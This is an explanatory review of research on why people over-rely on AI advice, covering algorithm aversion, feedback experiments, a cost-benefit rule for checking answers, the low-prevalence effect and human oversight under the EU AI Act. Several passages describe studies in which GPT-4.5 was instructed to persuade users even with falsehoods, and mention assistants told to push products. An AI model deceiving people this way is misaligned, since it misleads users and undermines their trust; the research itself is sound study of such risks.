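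These experts had given their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them from relying too much on it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Asking doctors for their opinion first does not require them to remember that the AI can be wrong.

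## Do ordinary users learn from experience when to distrust an AI?

Ordinary users can learn within a few conversations that an AI gives bad advice, but in the most direct experiments so far, they learned this only when someone told them whether its answers were right. They mostly learned how much to trust the AI in general, which doesn't help them decide when to doubt a particular answer.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule usually lacks the training and instruments that the operators in the spacecraft simulation had. But that person may ask hundreds of questions a year and could learn from the wrong answers.

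### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments on reactions to algorithms' errors suggest that people often overreact. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model also made predictions for these students.

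Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the correct answer. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for 10 more students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and 90% to 97% larger when ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Participants who saw both kinds of forecast were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better. Seeing a person's errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

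In the first experiment, seeing the model's errors made participants' beliefs about it more accurate but their choices worse. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to come within 5 percentiles of the correct answer 47% of the time, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 28%. Judging by what its forecasts would have earned, the true figure was about 18%. But the second group still overestimated their own forecasts, expecting them to come that close 33% of the time, when the true figure for people was about 14%.

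These participants had to accept or reject the model for all 10 forecasts at once, so they could not keep its good forecasts and discard its bad ones. The experiments are therefore evidence that seeing a tool make errors can lead people to use it less, but not that it helps them catch wrong answers.

In a later experiment by Prahl and Van Swol (2017), people also relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), which cites the experiment, suggests that participants may have expected too much of the algorithm to begin with.

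*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithmic judgment to human judgment. This fits the earlier result, because participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in its forecasts than in people's. People often seem to favor an algorithm at first and turn against it when they see its mistakes. Matters of taste are an exception. Logg and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on friends than on recommendation software for books, movies and jokes.

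People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in three experiments (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016). Chatbot users can rewrite anything they receive, which may be one reason why so few have stopped using chatbots despite their well-known errors.

Researchers define algorithm aversion differently, so some claims about it have nothing to do with learning from errors. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the term only when the algorithm is recognizably the better option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. By that measure, the rate was 45.1% among the general public and 44.4% at West Point, the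 US military academy, even on problems where people could confirm the right answer by eye. Those figures show a lot of underreliance, but they don't show that earlier errors caused it.

Dietvorst and colleagues also pointed out that people are much more willing to use an algorithm if they haven't seen it err. This matters for chatbots because their users often don't find out that an answer was wrong.

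### Five conversations with an advisor

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues tested what people learn about a chatbot with and without that information. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each. After each conversation, they answered the question again and learned whether they were right.

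The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In each conversation, the researchers assigned it an answer to argue for and told it to be as persuasive as possible, even if that meant stating falsehoods. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. It agreed with the student's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two.

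In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer. Before starting, all the students read that the advisor "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically about what it told them, so the experiment tested the effect of a track record on people who had already received a general warning.

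Three more experiments varied this design. The second, with 128 students, gave no feedback. The third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and replaced some of the conversations with a hint that stated an answer without any argument. The fourth recruited American adults online, gave them all feedback, and compared an AI advisor (GPT-5) with a human one. The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer after the last conversation.

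| Experiment | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had been right half the time | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, conversations | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third, conversations | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Fourth, AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Fourth, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

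When students in the first experiment were told whether the advisor's answers were right, they followed the bad advisor much less than the good one. Without this feedback, the advisor's track record made no significant difference in the second or third experiment, even after four wrong answers in a row.

The rates in the third experiment are lower because it used a different kind of last question. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student was unsure about, with average confidence just over 20%. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The paper's abstract presents the four percentages from these conversations as if they summarized all four experiments.

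### What feedback taught people

Even with feedback, 61% of students in the first experiment followed an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four. Because these students were unsure of their answers, the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Judging by the advisor's record, following it was also worse than ignoring it. When a question has only two possible answers, someone who expects the advisor to be wrong can choose the other one.

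The 61% is not a rate of overreliance, though, because the researchers made the advisor right about the last question for roughly half of the students. The third experiment is easier to interpret, because everyone who switched in the last conversation gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Feedback reduced that error from 48% to 21% among students with the bad advisor, but among those with the good advisor, the error was more common with feedback (67%) than without (38%).

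Jones and colleagues did not plan to test either change separately, but they found that feedback significantly increased the effect of the track record. If the pattern is real, feedback makes people less likely to follow a tool that is usually wrong, but more likely to accept the occasional mistakes of one that is usually right. The first experiment also fits this pattern. When the advisor with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, 23 of 24 students abandoned the right one.

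Popular chatbots are right much more often than they are wrong on most everyday questions, so users who got accurate feedback would mostly learn to accept the next answer. Their trust would better match the chatbot's average accuracy, but they would not get better at spotting its errors.

Students also gave in to a bad advisor more often when it could argue with them. Among students who received feedback, 21% gave in to the always-wrong advisor after a conversation, compared with 6% of those who saw only its hints. Across the third experiment, students changed 42% of their answers after conversations and 17% after hints.

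People trusted the AI before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer. After four conversations in which the AI was always right, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. The researchers conclude that people's trust in these systems starts high "and is lost rather than gained". People who start out trusting an advisor need a reason to stop, which helps explain why learning depends so heavily on feedback.

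### Knowing that the advisor is often wrong

Some users recognized that the advisor was unreliable and followed it anyway. At the end of the first experiment, students rated how often their advisor had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7. The bad advisor averaged 5.6 and the good one 3.0. Students with the bad advisor rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just followed it.

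These are group averages, so the students who followed the advisor may not be the ones who rated it worst. The students also rated the advisor after learning the answer to the last question, when some had just discovered that it had misled them again.

The same gap between ratings and behavior appeared without feedback. In the second experiment, students rated the always-wrong advisor as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0), but were just as likely to follow it. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the advisor disagreed with students who received no feedback, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right but only 48% of the time if it was wrong. They may have been sure enough of some answers to keep them, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

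People resisted false claims mainly when they already felt sure of the truth. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments and estimated that when people were 50% confident in their own answer, the AI was only about 1 percentage point better at arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When people were 90% confident, the gap was about 17 points. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence was a poor substitute for feedback. Students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade, but self-rated expertise in the subject made no difference.

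Students who knew that the advisor was often wrong could not tell why. On average, they rated the likelihood that it had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The advisor was in fact following instructions to mislead them, but the students saw only its arguments, which could look much the same in either case. The two problems call for different responses. Someone who discovers that a shopping assistant is bad at comparing warranties can check the warranties. If its owner has told it to push certain products, the user should doubt all of its recommendations, including those that look sound.

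Some features of these experiments probably made the AI unusually hard to resist. The researchers chose difficult questions, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about the same as guessing. They also told the AI to persuade people, whereas an ordinary chatbot makes mistakes without that instruction. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. Nobody in those experiments was paid for accuracy, and everyone had to answer without consulting other sources, so the results show whether people resisted wrong advice but not whether they would have checked it.

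All the participants without feedback were students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. Five short conversations are also very different from years of use. More experience might help, but in the second experiment students became no better at resisting the bad advisor from one conversation to the next.

### How quickly beliefs change

Even people who receive feedback after every answer often adjust their opinion of an AI too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults were given 10 tasks each in judging the grammar of sentences, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. For each task, they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI do it, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

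The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If the learner starts out believing that the AI is right with probability *p*, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from *S* earlier answers, then after *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones the new estimate is:

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

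Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on 10 earlier answers. After one wrong answer, their estimate should fall by 6 points, to 7 divided by 11, or about 64%. The participants adjusted in the right direction but on average only about half as far, which in this example would be a drop of about 3 points.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. When participants did change an estimate, they moved it by roughly as much as Bayes' rule would suggest. They were more likely to change an estimate when the result was further from what they had expected.

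People didn't necessarily ignore two-thirds of the feedback. Someone answering the same question for the thirtieth time may leave the slider where it is to save effort, or because a one-point change seems too small to report. The researchers also acknowledge that leaving out the unchanged estimates makes the remaining ones look more responsive. But the result fits a common experience with tools that are usually right, in which people reconsider only when an answer surprises them.

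*Learning to Trust* (2026) shows that people can also learn which answers to doubt. Participants saw only an AI's stated confidence in each answer and judged whether the answer was right. They found out immediately after each judgment whether it was correct. Over repeated attempts, they became more accurate and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This comes closer to what the strong form of the prediction requires than any of the experiments on algorithm aversion, because participants judged answers one at a time. But they saw a score that varied from one answer to the next and got feedback after every judgment, advantages that chatbot users usually lack. They also only had to say whether the AI was right, not decide whether to act on its answer.

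### When distrust spreads to the wrong task

People who learn that an AI is bad at one task may stop using it for another task that it does well. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to play farmers and predict how much water two invented crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants received a hint about which factors mattered for the easy crop, but had to work out the pattern for the hard one themselves.

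Participants first studied 20 examples that showed the AI's errors on each crop, then made 10 practice predictions with feedback. In the 10 paid rounds after that, they could use their own prediction for each crop or let the AI make the prediction. For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, the researchers added large errors to its predictions for only one crop.

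When the AI was bad at the hard crop, people used it less for the easy crop, although its predictions for the easy crop were just as good. Under one pattern of random variation in the crops' water needs, the share of easy predictions that people handed to the AI fell from 46% to 35%. Under a second pattern, it fell from 52% to 41%, but participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop hardly changed, so they used it less without clearly believing that it was worse at that task.

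Distrust did not spread in the same way from the easy crop to the hard one. When the AI was bad at the easy crop, the share of hard-crop predictions that people handed over to it did not change significantly under one pattern (78% to 73%) and rose from 71% to 82% under the other. Erlei and colleagues had not expected the rise. People may keep relying on a tool when they have no good method of their own, but the experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

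Trust can also carry over from one task to the next. In the experiment with grammar, trips and pictures, the AI was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who had just watched the AI do well with pictures would therefore expect too much of it on grammar. Biswas and colleagues also cite research by Richardson and colleagues in which a bad experience with one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

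Biswas and colleagues regard this carryover as irrational because the three tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because a real language model's performance on one task is some evidence about the next. A model that writes good code, for example, is often good at other things. This justification is weaker for the farmers, who had seen the AI's record on each crop separately.

When people use a general-purpose chatbot, their trust or distrust spreads from one task to another, which makes what they learn from experience less precise. A user who catches an invented citation may stop asking for help with spreadsheet formulas, which the chatbot handles well. Another user may accept an invented citation because they were pleased with the formulas.

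### Which everyday uses give feedback?

How much people can learn about a chatbot depends on what they use it for. Biswas and colleagues list running code, checking grammar and checking facts against citations as uses where people can verify the output. Jones and colleagues describe other uses where feedback comes late, has several possible causes or never comes.

| Use | What shows that the answer was wrong | When the user finds out |
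|---|---|---|
| Writing code | The program crashes or produces the wrong result | Often within seconds, but a security flaw can stay hidden for years |
| Looking up a fact with a citation | The source does not exist or does not support the claim | Within minutes, if the user opens the source |
| Help with a job application | The employer rejects it | Weeks later, and there may have been a stronger candidate |
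| Financial, diet or career advice | Money, health or work turns out worse than expected | Months or years later, if ever |
| Questions about history, relationships or politics | Often nothing decisive | Possibly never |

Code is unusual because programmers get feedback on an AI's errors even when they don't suspect any, which fits the fall in developers' trust. Users find out that an AI's citation is wrong only if they check it, so people who never check won't learn from these errors that they need to.

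Incomplete feedback can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 200 answers and 20 are wrong, but the person discovers only 4 of the errors. The chatbot will seem to have been right 98% of the time, when it was right 90% of the time. Those 4 errors are also a poor guide to the other 16, because people mostly discover the kinds that are easiest to see.

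## Why would someone who knows the tool errs still not check it?

People who know that an AI makes mistakes may still not check an answer because they expect, sometimes correctly, that checking will take more effort than it is worth.

A simple rule describes the choice. Checking an answer pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error. *L* is the loss the user would avoid by finding the error, and *c* is the time and effort checking takes.

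Suppose someone asks a chatbot which documents to bring to a passport office. If the list is wrong, they will waste a trip that takes 60 minutes. Comparing the list with the office's website takes 5 minutes and would reveal a mistake 80% of the time. Checking saves time on average if *p*, the probability that the list is wrong, is above 5 / (0.8 × 60), or about 10%.

At first this person thinks there is a 3% chance that the list is wrong. A check would take 5 minutes and save 1.4 on average, so they skip it. Then they read several news stories about hallucination, and their estimate rises to 8%. They are now much more aware of AI errors, but a check would save only 3.8 minutes, so they still skip it. If the stories had raised their estimate to 15%, a check would have saved 7.2 minutes, and they would have started checking every answer of this kind.

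Awareness can therefore rise a great deal without changing what a person does, and then a small further rise can change it completely. News also mostly raises people's estimates of how often AI answers are wrong in general, while the rule depends on their estimate of how likely one particular answer is to be wrong. People who think they can spot errors may put that estimate low whenever an answer looks fine.

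The other three quantities move the threshold, as the table shows for the passport example.

| What changes | Checking pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The check takes 1 minute instead of 5 | 2% |
| A mistake would cost 10 hours instead of 1 | 1% |
| The user bears only 10 of the 60 minutes lost | 63% |
| The check reveals only 5% of errors | Never |

A one-minute check would be worthwhile even for someone who had read no news and put the risk at 3%. Warnings worked in two of Vicente and Matute's experiments, perhaps because checking took little effort, although the researchers did not vary the effort required.

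### When someone else bears the loss

Suppose the user is an adviser who passes the list on to a client. If the list is wrong, the client wastes 50 minutes and the adviser spends 10 apologizing. An adviser who considers only their own time won't check the list unless they think the chance of error is at least 63%, so they could think it is probably wrong and still send it. Counting both people's time, checking saves time on average when the chance of error is above 10%, as before.

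More news about hallucination would do little, because the adviser already has serious doubts. A penalty for sending a bad list would do more, since it would shift some of the client's loss onto the adviser. Fines for lawyers work this way, but a lawyer who expects to escape a fine will give it less weight.

Most advisers also care about their clients and their own reputations, so few would behave as badly as this one. None of the experiments described below varied who bore the loss, so this explanation rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence about people using AI.

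### When the user cannot judge the answer

A patient who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together can reread the answer, but rereading will seldom reveal a mistake. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes, finds 5% of errors, and saves 60 minutes when it finds one. Even if the answer is certainly wrong, the check saves only 3 minutes on average, less than the time it takes. With these times, a check that finds fewer than one error in twelve takes longer than it saves on average, however much the user doubts the answer.

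The patient still has other options, such as ignoring the answer or asking a pharmacist. Ignoring the answer protects them if it is wrong, but they lose its benefit if it is right. Asking a pharmacist makes them much more likely to find an error but takes longer.

Experts can face the same problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that reviewers will find errors in AI-generated research harder to spot than those in human research. AI errors may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers know how to look for, and training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people. AI can also produce research faster than people can read it carefully. These reasons suggest that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors, but they aren't measurements of detection rates.

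### Making an answer easier to check

Most experiments found that people did not catch more errors when an AI explained its answers, although many researchers had hoped they would. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggested that this was because checking an explanation often took as much work as doing the task alone. In one earlier experiment, participants answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

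To test this idea, they ran five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some groups, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

In the first study, participants who saw only the AI's suggestions accepted more wrong ones in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where they could easily find the exit themselves. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in small or medium ones. Following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze with 2,500 squares.

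Later studies varied the AI's explanations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance at any difficulty level, because following them was as hard as solving the maze. Highlights that made an illegal step through a wall more obvious, for example by changing color after the wall, reduced overreliance further. In another study, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn a larger bonus for correct answers.

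These studies are direct evidence that overreliance depends on how much effort checking takes and how much people gain from it. Awareness of errors is unlikely to explain the differences, because everyone had practiced with the AI and seen it get about a fifth of the mazes wrong.

But the explanations were unusually helpful because they always revealed the AI's mistake to anyone who looked. A chatbot's explanation of an invented court case may also be invented. A link to the exact passage that supports a claim is closer to the highlighted path, if the user opens it. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that few existing techniques make checking an AI's answer much easier than doing the task by hand.

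### What happens when the tool improves

People have less reason to check a more accurate AI, so more errors can get through even though it makes fewer. Suppose people use two chatbots for 1,000 questions like the one about passports, know each chatbot's error rate and follow the rule exactly.

| | Older chatbot | Newer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 12% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 50 |
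| Do users check? | Yes | No |
| Errors that get through | 24 | 50 |
| Minutes spent checking | 5,000 | 0 |
| Minutes lost to errors | 1,440 | 3,000 |
| Total minutes | 6,440 | 3,000 |

The newer chatbot makes fewer than half as many errors as the older one, but users stop checking and accept every wrong answer instead of one in five. As a result, they accept twice as many errors. They are right to stop checking if they bear the losses themselves, because they save more than half of their time, even though the change looks like a sharp rise in overreliance. If clients bear the losses, the newer chatbot leaves them worse off despite making fewer errors.

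In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua proposed a mathematical model of the same problem and tested it on 181 professional recruiters. The recruiters decided which of 44 job applicants to interview based only on mathematical ability, which an international test of adult skills had already measured. Some recruiters received recommendations from an AI that their instructions described as right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. The version described as more than 99% accurate was always right. Everyone first practiced on 12 applications with feedback and then judged 32 without it.

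The table shows the results for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters. The final column combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so a confident mistake counts for less than a hesitant one.

| Accuracy of the AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10, including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
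| About 75% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| More than 99% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference came from recruiters with the weaker AI slowing down, although Dell'Acqua describes those with the stronger AI as falling asleep at the wheel. This partly supports the prediction, because people who read that an AI was wrong a quarter of the time took more care than people who read that it was wrong less often.

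The extra care achieved little. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in the score that includes confidence was borderline statistically significant. This may be because a job application reveals so little about someone's mathematical ability that looking at it for longer seldom exposes a bad recommendation.

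Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have done much better by just following it. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. For instance, one AI was described as having made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so it is unclear which words made recruiters slow down.

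In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the high-quality (85%) AI made slightly more correct decisions than those without AI, although that difference could be chance. These figures don't support the popular account that Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

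Even people who do check may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists have found this when people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

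Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found it in radiologists and airport security staff, and notes that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. These professionals know that targets exist, since their job is to find them, so lack of awareness does not explain the effect.

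People miss rare targets partly because they become quicker to decide that nothing is there. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that asking several people to look at the same image does not solve this, because they all share the same bias. Their attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason for missing the rare ones (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

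The effect is also hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs, but only one raised detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy used short bursts in which targets were common and participants were told whether they were right, and it also increased false alarms. Rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal across targets, but a target's frequency still affected performance more than its reward did.

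*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies these findings to AI and argues that very accurate output may become harder to verify, because inspectors are more likely to miss the few errors that remain. This is a plausible inference, but looking for a knife in an X-ray image differs from looking for a false sentence in a report, where a reader can check the sentence against a source.

The effect also doesn't cancel out the benefit of a more accurate tool. If people missed AI errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, they would miss 7% of the errors from a tool that was wrong half the time and 30% of the errors from one that was wrong 1% of the time. In 1,000 answers, that would be 35 missed errors with the first tool and 3 with the second. In the passport example, the drop in detection from 93% to 70% would raise the threshold for checking from 9% to 12%, so people would have slightly less reason to check.

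### People who check less but still overrule the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026) found that people put in less effort when an AI was confident but still made too little use of its predictions. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw the probability that each statement was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be accurate, so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated 80% likely were true, and explained this to participants. Participants could look things up and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20.

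Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. Spending less time in the first case follows the checking rule, because checking an answer that is almost surely right brings little benefit.

But participants did worse than the AI alone when it was fairly confident. When it rated statements 24% likely to be true, always answering "false" would have been right 76% of the time, while participants were right about 73%. Whenever the AI's rating was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better on average by following it.

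The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own judgment. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's tendency to discount the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. By contrast, professional radiologists in an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues discounted the AI but were not overconfident in themselves.

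People can spend less time on a question and still overrule the AI. Someone who sees a confident prediction may look nothing up, then reject the prediction on a hunch. This fits the finding that participants who used no outside sources were especially overconfident. In the second stage of the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that showing the AI's predictions reduced effort by 9% to 11% overall. Accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, so people gained more from the predictions than they lost by looking things up less.

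Dell'Acqua's recruiters also rejected too much good advice. Those who had read that their AI was right more than 99% of the time still overruled it on about 15% of applications, and were wrong every time. For people like these, more doubt about the AI would have led to worse decisions.

This kind of mistake does more harm when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate participants would have been with predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to web search. On its own, the model judged 86.4% of statements correctly. People making the final decisions with its help would have judged an estimated 83.0% correctly. With GPT-4o, letting people decide had raised estimated accuracy slightly, from 73.3% to 74.1%. The researchers did not run a new experiment, and the estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's ratings as they had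 to GPT-4o's.

### When is it a mistake not to check?

Not checking an answer is reasonable when a check isn't worth the time, given the actual chance of error, how useful the check would actually be, and the full loss an error would cause. Fok and Weld argued that this holds even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Overreliance means skipping a check that would have been worth the time.

People who know a chatbot errs can still fail to check it because they notice only some of its errors and so underestimate the risk. A user who thinks it gets 3% of passport questions wrong, when the true figure is 15%, will skip a worthwhile check. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that the gap between perceived and actual risk widens with use, because every satisfactory answer encourages more reliance while serious failures may be too rare to correct it.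 They offer this as a concept and have no data on how common it is. The idea is plausible because, in the experiments on feedback, people who received none learned little about a bad advisor.

News and warnings could help this user, because the tool's true error rate is high enough to justify checking but the user believes it is too low. They would not help the adviser who knows the risk but leaves the client to bear the loss, or the patient who cannot judge the answer.

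Sometimes people miss an error because their attention lapses, not because they chose to skip checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues present overreliance as a strategic decision, and their results show that people respond to how much effort checking takes and what they gain from it. But some students in the spacecraft simulation made the effort to open every reading they needed and still didn't notice what the readings showed. In some cases, such lapses are a rival explanation to the strategic one, and both can be true of the same person on different days.

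A habit of checking or not checking also takes too little account of the stakes. Someone who has sensibly stopped checking a chatbot's recipes, where a mistake means a bad dinner, may not start again when asking about a drug dose. If a mistake in the passport example would waste 10 hours instead of one, the threshold for checking falls to a 1% chance of error, so a tool that is right 97% of the time is still worth checking.

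## Can oversight rest on skeptical users?

Many AI safeguards work only if a person doubts the AI at the right moment. In most tests people did not, although some professionals did better when they had their own information about a case and the authority to overrule the AI.

Three common safeguards make different demands on people.

| Safeguard | What the person must notice | Information and time available |
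|---|---|---|
| "Can make mistakes" notice | Which answers are wrong | The answer, plus whatever the person looks up in their own time |
| Human oversight under the EU AI Act | Malfunctions, odd results and their own tendency to over-rely | Instructions and tools from the system's maker, with no minimum time |
| Approving an AI agent's actions | One dangerous command among dozens or hundreds of safe ones | The text of the command, often in the middle of other work |

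### Notices and terms of service

ChatGPT's notice asks users to check important information, and terms of service often make users responsible for checking what they rely on. Neither helps users tell which answers are wrong, because the same words apply to every answer. In the experiments on warnings, similar notices led participants to accept wrong answers less often on some tasks but had no detectable effect on others. Nobody appears to have published data on how often notices lead ordinary users to check an answer.

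Courts have used warnings as a safeguard too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested in the next two years, at sentencing, but required a list of concerns about the program to accompany the scores. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this left judges with conflicting guidance. The court praised such tools as accurate and reliable, but also warned that they could be full of errors and biases. A judge can learn from the list that some scores are wrong, but not which ones.

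Green cites evidence from several places that American judges often override such programs' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raises the number of people in jail. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Not every override is a mistake, since a judge may know something that the score leaves out. But these findings suggest that people can be very skeptical of a tool and still overrule it in the wrong cases.

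### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more than a notice for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and criminal justice. The European Commission's *Article 14* (July 2026 text), the rule on human oversight, requires companies that make these systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, detect malfunctions, overrule outputs, stop the systems and "remain aware" of automation bias.

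The article is in force, but companies do not have to comply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July 2026 moved the high-risk deadlines to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. So nobody can say yet how well the article works in practice.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that Article 14 requires makers to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce the bias itself. They see a considerable risk that makers will just add a notice, and argue that the article should be read as requiring measures that work. Makers also don't control some of the main causes of the bias, such as heavy workloads, which are up to the organization using the system. That organization must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,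 but its duties don't explicitly mention automation bias.

A violation would be hard to prove because one wrong decision seldom shows that someone over-relied on an AI, and people may disagree about whether a decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose maker considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Suppose it picks 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men for interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. An attentive overseer could reasonably attribute the gap to either discrimination or chance.

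European Commission researchers found little sign that people filter out discriminatory AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed 55% of the recommendations in both cases. They were skeptical enough to reject nearly half of the advice, but no more skeptical of the biased AI than of the fair one. In interviews described in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which knowing more about AI errors would not change.

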